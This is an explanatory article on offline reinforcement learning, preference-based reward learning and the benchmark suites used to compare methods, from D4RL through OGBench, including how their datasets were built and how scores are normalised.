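# Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks and their use for comparing preference-based learning methods

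## Background: learning from recorded behaviour and from comparisons

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded interactions and their rewards, without collecting new data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a numerical reward, adjusts its behaviour and acts again. Researchers compare offline methods on shared datasets, most of them recorded in simulators. They also use these datasets to test preference-based learning. They hide the rewards, supply judgements that one stretch of behaviour is better than another, and measure how well a method learns the task from those judgements.

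### One example: a robot on one leg

Hopper is a standard test problem in which a simulated two-dimensional robot must move forward without falling. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. Details are in the *Hopper* documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments.

The *state* is a list of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The *action* is a list of three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. After each action the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a *reward*, which by default is

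reward = 1 (while upright) + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

A robot moving at 2 metres per second with all three torques at full strength earns a reward of 1 + 2 − 0.003 = 2.997 for that step. The robot is upright, roughly, when its torso is more than 0.7 metres high and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. An episode ends when the robot is no longer upright, or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

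A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is usually a neural network that takes in the 11 numbers and outputs torques. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode or part of one. A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode collects a return of about 1,000. Gymnasium lists a return threshold of 3,800 for the task, and reaching it takes an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second without falling.

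Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of its original value. The aim is then to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return.

One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates it by repeatedly moving Q(s, a) towards a target:

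$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over every action available in s′. The estimate for one state therefore depends on the estimate for the next.

### Learning without trying

In the offline setting, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the data, such as a trained agent, a planner, a hand-written controller or a person. The algorithm often has no description of it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as one motivation in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which set much of the field's vocabulary. Letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unsafe, but hospitals already hold long records of treatments and their outcomes.

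The simplest way to use such a list is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and ignores the rewards. A cloned policy is about as good as the behaviour it copies, but its mistakes can compound over long episodes. A small mistake can bring the robot into a posture that the recordings never contained, where the network's accuracy on recorded states guarantees nothing, and further mistakes follow. Levine and colleagues restate a known bound: if the clone errs on a fraction ε of recorded states and an episode lasts H steps, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε, even when every recorded action was the right one. If the learner could visit new states and receive the right action there too, the guarantee would improve to Hε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, Hε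 is one mistake, while H²ε is 1,000, which is every step of the episode and therefore no useful guarantee. These are worst cases, and clones often do much better in practice.

Offline RL goes beyond cloning by using the rewards to find a policy better than the one that made the recordings. Such a policy must sometimes act differently from the recorded one, and the central difficulty is estimating the value of actions that were never recorded. Suppose that in some mid-air posture the recorded Hopper always applied a gentle torque at the knee. The Q-network still outputs a value for a violent torque, but that value is an extrapolation. If all actions in this posture are truly worth 100, the network might estimate 100 for the recorded action, 93 for one untried action and 112 for the violent torque. The maximum in the Q-learning target selects 112. The error then enters the target for the preceding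 state, and from there the targets for earlier states, while the policy learns to prefer the violent torque.

Online, the robot would soon try the violent torque, fall, and lower its estimate, but offline nothing in the data contradicts the mistake. Tucker and Levine (2020) make the same point with a maze in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If no recorded agent ever took a certain turn, there is no way to tell from the data whether that turn leads to the goal.

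The effect is large enough to ruin training. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which soft actor-critic, a strong online algorithm, was trained on recorded data from a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The policy's actual return rose at first and then collapsed. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, even though it looked like overfitting. But the same tutorial describes a robotic grasping system that learned well from about 500,000 logged attempts with an ordinary Q-learning method, although further practice on the robot still improved it considerably. Coverage seems to explain much of the difference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), plain Q-learning on a fixed dataset works well when the recordings cover the relevant actions and degrades as coverage gets worse. Researchers are still proposing remedies, including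 *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Pessimism and the standard algorithms

Most remedies use *pessimism*, which means penalising actions or states that the data cover poorly. Online algorithms often do the reverse and add a bonus for unfamiliar actions or states, since a bad guess wastes only a trial.

An algorithm can be pessimistic by holding the policy close to the behaviour policy, or by lowering the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) takes the second route, and its loss function shows the idea plainly. To the usual squared error between Q and its target, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add the term

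$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] \right)$$

where μ is a distribution that favours the actions with the highest current Q-values. Minimising this term pushes down the values of actions that look attractive and pushes up the values of actions that someone actually took. In the example above, the 112 comes down unless the recordings support it. With a large enough α, and under some technical conditions, the value that the method assigns to its own policy is with high probability no higher than the true one.

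Pessimism also has a theoretical justification. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a pessimistic method needs data only on the states and actions that a good policy would reach, whereas other analyses require data on all of them. However, pessimism limits improvement, because a policy tied closely to mediocre recordings stays mediocre. A side effect of pessimism, the "survival instinct", matters greatly for preference learning. It is a tendency to stay within the recorded behaviour over the long run, even when the rewards are wrong.

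Four algorithms recur in the benchmark literature:

- **AWR** (advantage-weighted regression), from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, imitates the recorded actions but gives exponentially more weight to those that led to a better return than is usual from that state.
- **CQL** learns deliberately low Q-values for actions that the data do not support, and then chooses the actions with the highest remaining values.
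- **IQL** (implicit Q-learning), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an unrecorded action: it estimates how good the best recorded actions are in each state, then imitates the recorded actions with AWR's kind of weighting.
- **Decision Transformer**, from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from recent states and actions and from the return still to come, so that a user can request a high return at test time.

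Researchers disagree about how much offline RL needs value estimates such as Q-values. Chen and colleagues trained a model without Q-values, using only random walks through a small graph, and obtained shortest paths from it. Kostrikov and colleagues respond that methods which do not pass values back from step to step do well on locomotion tasks such as Hopper but very poorly on harder mazes, where a good route has to combine pieces of several bad ones. Chen and colleagues also found that cloning only the best-scoring part of each dataset could match or beat dedicated offline RL methods where data were plentiful. They treat this form of cloning as a diagnostic, since finding the right fraction to keep requires testing candidates in the simulator.

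### Learning from comparisons

Everything so far assumes that someone has written a reward function. This takes one line for Hopper but is hard for tasks such as "drive considerately" or "tidy the kitchen", where people find it easier to say which of two examples is better.

Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of behaviour, called *segments*, and picks the better one, declares them equal, or says they cannot be compared. This answer is called a *preference label*. The method discards pairs the person cannot compare. It then trains a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to assign a reward to every step so that preferred segments have higher total rewards.

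The link between step rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the summed predicted rewards of the two segments. The probability that the labeller prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Then e³ ≈ 20.09 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the probability is 20.09 / 27.48, or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

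To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the labelled pairs:

$$-\left[\, y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y) \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

with y = 1 if the labeller preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. With sums of 3 and 2, a label in favour of the first segment costs 0.31 and a label in favour of the second costs 1.31. Training shifts the predicted rewards to bring the total cost down. The recipe has hardly changed since; *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula and the same loss.

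The formula assumes that the labeller's errors are random, frequent when two segments are close in quality and rare when they are far apart. Real people may err more systematically, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, warns that a wrong model of the labeller can lead to a poorly inferred reward. The plain sum also implies that the labeller does not care when in the segment the good part happens.

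Labels also don't fully determine the reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between equally long segments, because both sums rise by the same amount, so the labels cannot show where zero lies. This matters in Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, because staying up longer raises the total reward if every step earns a positive reward but lowers it if every step earns a negative one. A label also doesn't show which step made a segment good. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) analyse how this affects the amount of data needed when each complete episode has a single score. The number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as H⁴/ε², and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Comparisons between complete episodes suffice at the same rate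 in H, up to constants. This is some reassurance that comparisons can substitute for scores, though benchmark experiments mostly compare short segments, which the theorem does not cover.

### The two-stage procedure

Preference learning was originally a loop, described in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), in which the current policy produces new behaviour, a labeller compares pieces of it, and the algorithm refits the reward model and improves the policy. If the policy learns an odd movement that the reward model overrates, that movement can appear in the next round of comparisons, where the labeller can judge it worse.

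The offline version goes through its two stages once. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. In the first stage, the researcher draws pairs of segments from the recorded dataset, obtains labels for them and fits a reward model. The model then computes a reward for every transition in the dataset, including the great majority that no labeller saw, and the researcher puts these values in place of the true rewards. In the second stage, an ordinary offline RL algorithm, such as CQL or IQL, trains on the relabelled dataset as it would on any other. The researcher uses the true reward again only at the end, to measure how much the finished policy earns in the simulator.

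The design is convenient because any reward model will work with any offline algorithm, but it makes results harder to interpret. A good final score may reflect an accurate reward model, a strong offline algorithm, or recordings so good that almost any method would have done well.

Results in offline RL depend heavily on who or what made the recordings, as Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) found in *D4RL*, the best-known collection of shared datasets. A difference in score between two methods can therefore count as evidence about which is better only if researchers train both on the same recordings and test them in the same way.

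## How D4RL and later suites were built

Before 2020, most groups working on offline RL made their own datasets. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which was to train an expert agent online and then keep either its training history or episodes produced by a few saved versions of it. Because each group trained its own agents, two papers could both report results on Hopper but use different data. There was also no common testing procedure.

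The data also failed to separate good methods from ordinary ones. In 2019, Wu, Tucker and Nachum found that simple baselines did about as well on such recordings as newly proposed algorithms, which was one reason Fu and colleagues built D4RL. Tucker and Levine call the old way of collecting data artificial because it starts by training an agent through trial and error, which offline RL is supposed to make unnecessary. Hospital records, by contrast, come from doctors, who know things about their patients that they don't record.

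### Why the designers chose simulators

Real logs alone provide no good way to evaluate a finished policy, because they don't contain the outcomes of any new actions it takes. Researchers could run the policy on the real system, but Fu and colleagues point out that most laboratories cannot put a learned policy into a real car. Other groups would also find such a test hard to repeat.

The alternative is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the return of one policy from recordings of another. A common version weights each recorded episode by the probability that the new policy would have taken those actions, divided by the probability that the old one took them. This weight is a product over all the steps, which makes it very unstable. An episode of 50 steps gets a weight of about 9,100 if the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, and about 0.00001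 if it is 0.8 times as likely. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a handful of episodes. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 ad-placement contest run by the company Criteo, in which the estimates varied so much that the best entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, despite an unusually large dataset.

D4RL therefore pairs each fixed training dataset with a simulator for testing. Its authors chose simulators already in heavy use by other researchers, such as MuJoCo for robots and CARLA for driving, which restricted the choice of tasks. They left out recommender systems because the available simulators relied on crude models of users, and they acknowledge that the suite barely covers highly random environments, such as financial markets or medicine. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same gap two years later. Apart from Atari games, the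 existing datasets had too few tasks with random dynamics, and only one group of tasks changed over time.

### The difficulties that D4RL was meant to contain

To choose the data, the designers listed difficulties they expected in real logs, then built or borrowed datasets that contain them. This produced 42 datasets in seven *domains*, or families of tasks.

Data are *narrow* when they cover few of the situations and actions that could occur. In a medical example from Fu and colleagues, doctors treat all their very sick patients, few of whom survive, and send home all the mildly ill ones, nearly all of whom recover. A naive algorithm could infer that the treatment kills, because the records contain no very sick patients who went without it. D4RL's examples of narrow data are Adroit, in which a person or a trained expert repeats one skilled hand movement, and the walking and running tasks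 of Gym-MuJoCo, where a single trained agent often supplies all the data.

Large logs are often by-products of some other activity. Recordings of human drivers show how to drive well, but perhaps none of those drivers was heading to the learner's destination. D4RL calls such data *undirected and multitask* and uses it in its two maze domains, its kitchen domain and its CARLA driving tasks.

AntMaze and Adroit have *sparse rewards*. The simulated ant, for instance, receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 at all other times. Such tasks are hard online because the agent must first find the goal by exploring and then work out which of its earlier actions led there. An offline learner doesn't explore, so its score depends on how well it assigns credit to earlier actions. Online experiments can't easily separate this from exploration.

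*Suboptimal* data, meaning recordings of mediocre behaviour, were already common before D4RL. Gym-MuJoCo continues that tradition with half-trained agents.

A less obvious difficulty is that the learner may be unable to model the policy that generated the data. Many algorithms estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to take each recorded action. They assume that the policy was *Markovian*, meaning that these probabilities depended only on the recorded state. People often break this assumption by reacting to something that the state leaves out, and so do controllers with a memory. The controller that steers through D4RL's mazes may turn left at a junction on one visit and right on the next because it is heading for a different place, but the recorded state doesn't include the destination. A clone trained on both visits learns to turn left half the time. Even without memory, a person or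 a hand-written program may follow a rule that the learner's network cannot reproduce. Adroit's human recordings, Flow and CARLA test this case.

The last item on the list was realism. Adroit, the kitchen, Flow and CARLA come closest to practical applications, although all four are simulations.

### How the recordings were made

**Maze2D.** A ball must travel through a flat maze to a fixed place. A program produced the recordings as follows:

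1. It picks a random goal in the maze.
2. A planner computes a route to that goal and marks it with a series of waypoints.
3. A controller pushes the ball towards the next waypoint, harder when the ball is far away and more gently when it is already moving fast.
4. Once the ball is close enough to the waypoint, the controller switches to the following one.
5. When the ball arrives at the goal, the program picks a new goal and plans again.

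The program never aims for the test goal except by chance, but the ball passes through most of the maze many times.

**AntMaze** replaces the ball in Maze2D with a four-legged robot with eight joints, so the learner has to discover how to walk as well as where to go. Fu and colleagues first trained a policy that walks the robot to a given point, then used the Maze2D planner to choose the points. In the basic dataset, the robot always walks from the same start to the same goal. In the "diverse" datasets, both are random. For the "play" datasets, Fu and colleagues picked sets of starts and goals by hand, and those goals need not include the one used in testing.

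The **Gym-MuJoCo** domain uses the locomotion tasks Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The "random" data comes from an untrained policy network with random weights. The "medium" data is a million steps from the half-trained policy of a soft actor-critic agent that was trained online and stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything in the agent's replay buffer up to the moment it reached the medium level, so it is much smaller than "medium" but more varied. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and half-trained behaviour. D4RL introduced mixtures of this kind and predicted that algorithms that hold the policy close to the average recorded behaviour would do poorly on them.

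In Adroit, a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The "human" datasets hold 25 demonstrations per task, recorded from a person by motion capture. The "expert" datasets come from a policy that learned from demonstrations and then improved through online training. The "cloned" datasets are half human demonstrations and half data collected by running a policy trained to imitate them. They represent the case where a practitioner has a few demonstrations and collects extra data with little effort by running a first attempt at a policy.

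In **FrankaKitchen**, a robot arm must bring several objects into a given arrangement, for example with the microwave open and the kettle on the right burner. All the data are human demonstrations recorded through a virtual-reality interface for an earlier project. In the "complete" dataset, every demonstration performs the whole task in order. In the "partial" dataset, most demonstrations do other things, but some solve the whole task, so a learner could succeed by picking out those. In the "mixed" dataset, no demonstration solves the whole task, so the learner must put the solution together from parts.

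Flow is a traffic simulator in which the policy controls automated cars on a ring road or at a merge. Its data come from a standard mathematical model of human driving or from random acceleration. In CARLA, hand-written controllers drive a car around a figure of eight or through a small town, where they turn at random at junctions. The learner sees only small camera images. Omi and colleagues say that most later papers leave out both domains.

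The sizes below are those of the original release.

| Domain | Datasets | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | small, medium and large maze | 1, 2 and 4 million |
| AntMaze | six | 1 million each |
| Gym-MuJoCo | random, medium | 1 million each |
| | medium-replay | about 101,000 to 201,000 |
| | medium-expert | 2 million each |
| Adroit | human | 5,000 to 11,310 |
| | cloned, expert | 500,000 or 1 million |
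| FrankaKitchen | complete | 3,680 |
| | partial, mixed | 136,950 each |
| Flow | four | 1 million each |
| CARLA | lane, town | 100,000 and 2 million |

These choices also affect preference learning, because many preference datasets reuse D4RL's recordings and labellers can compare only the behaviour in them.

### Stitching

Several of these datasets test *stitching*, an algorithm's ability to combine parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. In the standard example, one recording goes from A to B, another goes from B to C, and the algorithm must get from A to C.

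Suppose each leg takes five steps, the only reward is 1 for reaching C, and the discount factor is 0.9. On the leg from B to C, the last step has a Q-value of 1, the step before it has 0.9, and the first step out of B has 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The last step of the other recording arrives at B. Its reward is 0, but its target includes the best value available at B, so its Q-value becomes 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.59. The values keep passing backwards until the first step out of A gets 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The algorithm can now learn to walk from A to B, although the recording of that walk contains no reward.

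A method that imitates only the best-scoring recordings would fail here. It would discard the leg from A to B, which has a return of zero, and would then have no example of what to do at A. Kostrikov and colleagues could therefore use mazes to argue for methods that pass values back from step to step.

In a real dataset, two recordings rarely contain exactly the same state. Two ants may cross the same junction with their legs in different positions, and stitching works only if the network treats the two states as similar enough. The kitchen tasks require more of this generalization than the mazes, because the arm's movements are complicated and two demonstrations seldom pass through the same posture.

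### What the first evaluation found

Fu and colleagues ran nine offline methods, including behaviour cloning, and compared them with soft actor-critic trained online. They mostly used default settings and averaged over three training runs, so small differences between scores mean little. The results reflect the methods available around 2020. Scores here are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100.

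The methods did best on data from trained agents, the kind earlier papers had tested them on. They could match the expert when trained on expert data, and could often improve on mediocre data. Mixtures of the two were harder to learn from. On HalfCheetah, behaviour cloning scored 36.1 with the medium data and 35.8 with medium-expert, even though half of the latter came from an expert. Most algorithms showed the same pattern outside Hopper, but CQL reached 111.0 on Walker2d's medium-expert data.

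Almost every method did badly on the larger mazes. An AntMaze score is roughly the percentage of attempts in which the ant reaches the goal. CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the two medium-sized mazes, where every other method scored zero except for one score of 8.0. On the two large mazes, CQL scored about 15 and no other method scored above 7. Because so many scores were zero, the authors had to show that the tasks were possible. They plotted the recorded paths and found that the ants had walked each corridor several times. They also argued that the tasks were possible because the ball had solved mazes with the same planner. CQL's scores are better evidence of this, at least for the medium mazes.

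Online soft actor-critic scored zero on every AntMaze dataset too. The only reward is at the goal, so an agent that explores at random may never receive it, whereas the datasets contain recordings of ants walking all over the maze. Fu and colleagues count this as a success for offline RL, since a fixed dataset can help when exploration is the main obstacle.

Methods still performed poorly on small human datasets. In the hammering task, behavioral cloning scored 125.6 when trained on a million expert steps but only 1.5 when trained on the 25 human demonstrations. The best method on the human data scored 4.4.

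The kitchen results show how hard it is to vary one property at a time. Cloning scored 33.8 on "complete" and 47.5 on "mixed", although the mixed data contain no full solution. The robot put about 1.4 objects in place after training on "complete" and 1.9 after training on "mixed". The mixed dataset is 37 times as large, which probably outweighed the better quality of the complete one. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the ability to stitch.

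### RL Unplugged: images, memory and tuning

In the same year, Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain released a second large suite, *RL Unplugged*. They wanted tasks with camera images, actions of up to 56 dimensions, or a need to remember earlier observations, which D4RL mostly lacked. The suite has 46 Atari games, nine control tasks, seven tasks in which a simulated humanoid or rodent navigates using a camera on its body, and four tasks that can include complications found in real machines, such as delays.

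Most of the data in RL Unplugged come from the complete training runs of online agents. Each Atari game has five runs of 50 million transitions. For the control and locomotion tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues sampled the episodes and then removed two-thirds of the successful ones, so that a learner could not succeed just by copying them. The real-world RL tasks use data from fixed policies at about 75% of full performance. Fu and colleagues objected that recordings of this kind still come from online RL and therefore share the weakness of the older datasets. Gulcehre and colleagues described D4RL's tasks as fully observable, which is accurate for most of them but not for CARLA.

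RL Unplugged also drew attention to tuning. Researchers usually choose an offline algorithm's settings, such as the strength of its pessimism, by running many trained policies in the simulator and reporting the best. This would not be possible with a real system such as a power plant. It also favours algorithms with many settings, since they get more chances to find a lucky combination. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore divided their tasks into those where researchers may tune in the simulator and those where they must choose settings without it. For the second group, they simply reused the settings that had worked best on the tunable tasks from the same domain. D4RL recommends a similar split.

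Behaviour cloning was among the best methods on the locomotion tasks and on the hardest control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. No offline method matched online training on the hard control tasks. Cloning did poorly on Atari. One likely reason is that the Atari datasets mix play from agents at every stage of training, so a clone copies a lot of bad play.

### V-D4RL: the same data types in pictures

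D4RL's robots mostly receive their exact joint positions and speeds. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) introduced V-D4RL to study what happens when the learner sees only images. The suite uses three simulated bodies: a walker, a running "cheetah" and a humanoid.

V-D4RL follows D4RL's recipe almost unchanged. Soft actor-critic agents trained on exact state readings, and a copy was saved every 10,000 frames. The first copy that consistently earned more than 500 out of a possible 1,000 became the medium policy, and the fully trained one became the expert. The data collected with these agents contains rendered images in place of the joint readings. Because images take up more memory, a typical dataset has 100,000 transitions, often a tenth of the size of its D4RL counterpart. Other versions add visual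 distractions or change the physics of the body.

While choosing an agent to generate the data, the authors found that data from an agent trained on images made the tasks much easier for every method. They suggest that such an agent learns movements that are easy to follow on camera, perhaps with fewer limbs hidden behind others. If so, two datasets with the same average return can differ greatly in difficulty.

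The best method depended on the type of data. On the walker's medium-replay data, a method that first learns a model of the environment scored 56.5 out of 100 and behaviour cloning scored 16.5. On the expert data, cloning scored 91.5 and the model-based method 4.8. No method worked well on the humanoid. Later results with other algorithms are similar. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that cloning generally beats CQL on this suite and that a carefully tuned newer method beats cloning only slightly.

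### D5RL: replacing a saturated benchmark

Within a few years, parts of D4RL had become too easy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) includes a baseline that clones only the best 10% of the recorded episodes. This baseline scored 102.1 on Hopper's medium-expert data and 108.5 on Walker2d's, both above the reference expert, so new algorithms have little left to gain on such datasets. But it scored about zero on D4RL's human demonstrations of pen-twirling.

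Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) proposed *D5RL* as a successor to D4RL. They argued that D4RL's locomotion data still came mostly from training runs, that its mazes offered little variety, and that its simplified walking robots had no real counterparts. D5RL simulates three real robots: the four-legged A1, the Franka arm and the small, cheap WidowX arm.

For the A1 robot, D5RL's designers trained agents to walk at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second and recorded them from their first attempts to expert level. One task requires walking at 0.75 metres per second, which is within the recorded range, and another requires 1.25, which is outside it. In a third, the robot must cross bumpy ground after learning only from recordings on flat ground. The designers expected offline training to give the robot a basic ability, such as not falling over, and further practice in the simulator to improve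 it. D5RL therefore also measures performance after such practice, which D4RL did not set out to do.

People with different levels of skill operated the Franka arm by remote control to record nearly 20 hours of kitchen work. The data include 500 expert demonstrations and 1,000 episodes of "play", in which the operators handled objects in no particular order. The objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera angles vary between episodes. The WidowX arm has to sort a shoe and a toy into the right bins, and its data come from a clumsy scripted program that usually fails to complete the whole task.

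D5RL reverses D4RL's meanings of "mixed" and "partial". Complete solutions appear in the partial data in D4RL but in the mixed data in D5RL. In D5RL's partial setting, the four required objects never appear together in one recording. Rafailov and colleagues do not count this setting as stitching, because no chain of recorded states leads to the solution.

Behaviour cloning was again hard to beat. On the camera version of the original kitchen with the mixed data, cloning scored 0.461 out of 1, IQL 0.457 and CQL zero. The paper concludes that current RL methods do not reliably outperform cloning on realistic robot tasks, though its results include some exceptions. IQL clearly beat cloning on one A1 task, with 0.932 against 0.684, and an extension of IQL with a more flexible policy network scored 0.25 on one sorting dataset where cloning scored 0.084.

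### OGBench: goals in place of rewards

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) poses a different problem, *goal-conditioned* RL. Its datasets contain no rewards, and the algorithm must learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. At test time it receives a goal state to reach. Researchers had been studying this problem with D4RL's mazes and kitchen, but those have one goal each, so a policy meant for many goals was often tested on only one. OGBench has 85 datasets in eight types of environment, and each environment has five test goals. The score is the average success rate.

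Park and colleagues distinguish ordinary stitching, which combines the good parts of mediocre recordings into better behaviour, from *goal stitching*, which helps even when every recording is perfect. For example, if each demonstration moves one block as well as possible, the learner still has to join two demonstrations to move two blocks. They classify D4RL's AntMaze as not requiring goal stitching. One possible reason is that an ant walking between random places will sometimes cover most of the test route in a single episode.

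OGBench's tasks are also much longer. The longest task in D4RL's AntMaze needs about 400 steps, while a humanoid in OGBench's largest maze needs about 3,000. One puzzle takes up to 24 manipulations. Some environments behave randomly, which addresses a gap in D4RL. To avoid early saturation, the designers aimed to have at least one task of each type on which the best existing method succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time. Those successes also show that the data suffice to solve the task.

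Benchmark designers disagree about whether to use human or synthetic data. Rafailov and colleagues collected human recordings because real robots will learn from such data. Park and colleagues prefer synthetic data for research on algorithms because they can change one property of a dataset, regenerate it and see which methods perform worse. The kitchen results in D4RL, where size and quality changed together, support their argument. However, synthetic data cannot show whether a ranking of algorithms would hold for human recordings. Omi and colleagues cite a study of human demonstrations in which conclusions from machine-generated data did not always hold for human data.

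OGBench also supports ordinary offline RL. Its "single-task" versions each fix one goal and add a reward that changes at only a few moments in an episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a standard set of 50 of these tasks, drawn from ten environments, for all its experiments.

### What researchers use in 2026

None of the later suites has displaced D4RL. In September 2026 Omi and colleagues still called it the most widely used benchmark in the field, although its original code is no longer maintained and they used Minari, a newer library that hosts remade versions of the datasets. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes D4RL as the standard for offline continuous control and notes that newer papers are adding OGBench. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and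 colleagues, 2026) tests its algorithm on D4RL and another collection, NeoRL.

| Suite | Source of the data | Observations | What it tests | Rewards or goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL (2020) | Planners, hand-written controllers, trained agents, people | Mostly state readings; images in CARLA | Narrow, undirected and mediocre data; sparse rewards; stitching | Rewards |
| RL Unplugged (2020) | Agents trained online | State readings or images | High-dimensional actions, memory, tuning without the simulator | Rewards |
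| V-D4RL (2022) | Agents at several stages of training | Images | D4RL's data types in pictures, visual distractions, changed physics | Rewards |
| D5RL (2024) | Trained agents, scripted programs, people using remote control | State readings for walking; images and joint readings for arms | Realistic robots, varied scenes, tasks with several stages, later online practice | Rewards |
| OGBench (2024) | Synthetic recordings made in simulators | State readings or images | Goal stitching, long tasks, randomness | Goals; rewards in the single-task versions |

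## Scoring and ranking algorithms on shared data

A return of 3,000 nearly matches that of D4RL's reference expert on Hopper but is about a quarter of the expert's return on HalfCheetah. Researchers therefore rescale returns before averaging them over tasks. The rescaling, the version of the data, the amount of tuning and the number of training runs can all affect which algorithm looks best.

### The normalised score

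Most offline RL papers report a score that Fu and colleagues defined for D4RL:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

The return is undiscounted and averaged over test episodes. The random return is the average over 100 episodes in which an agent picks every action uniformly at random. "Expert" means something different in each group of domains:

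| Domain | What scores 100 |
|---|---|
| Maze2D, Flow | The hand-designed controller that collected the data |
| AntMaze, FrankaKitchen, CARLA | An estimate of the highest possible score |
| Adroit | A policy that cloned human demonstrations and then improved through RL |
| Gym-MuJoCo | A soft actor-critic agent |

Scores can exceed 100 on some tasks. In D4RL's first evaluation, one method scored 196.4 on data from Flow's merging traffic task. In the kitchen tasks, 100 means that all four objects are in place, so each object is worth 25 points.

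*Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the D4RL score, lists a random return of −280 and an expert return of 12,135 for HalfCheetah. Behaviour cloning on the medium data had a return of 4,196 in the first evaluation, so its score is 100 × (4,196 + 280) / (12,135 + 280) = 36.1. All of a robot's datasets share the same two reference returns, so a perfect copy of a half-trained agent scores far below 100. Maze2D is an exception because each maze has its own pair, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021).

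A point also represents different amounts of return in different tasks. With the Adroit reference returns in *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022), one point equals about 131 units of return in the hammering task and about 30 in pen-twirling.

The choice of expert matters a great deal. As an illustration with round numbers, take a HalfCheetah policy with a return of 8,000 and let the random return be 0:

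| What scores 100 | Return of the reference | Score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An expert like D4RL's | 12,000 | 67 |
| An expert 1.34 times as strong, like Minari's | 16,080 | 50 |
| The average of a mediocre dataset, as in JumpStart | 5,000 | 160 |

All three conventions are in use. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, report that their HalfCheetah expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, and their Walker2d expert 1.49 times. For JumpStart, Omi and colleagues divided each policy's return by the average return of its training dataset, because Minari has reference returns only for the datasets that come from D4RL and they wanted one procedure for all datasets. They also write scores as fractions, so the last policy in the table would score 1.6.

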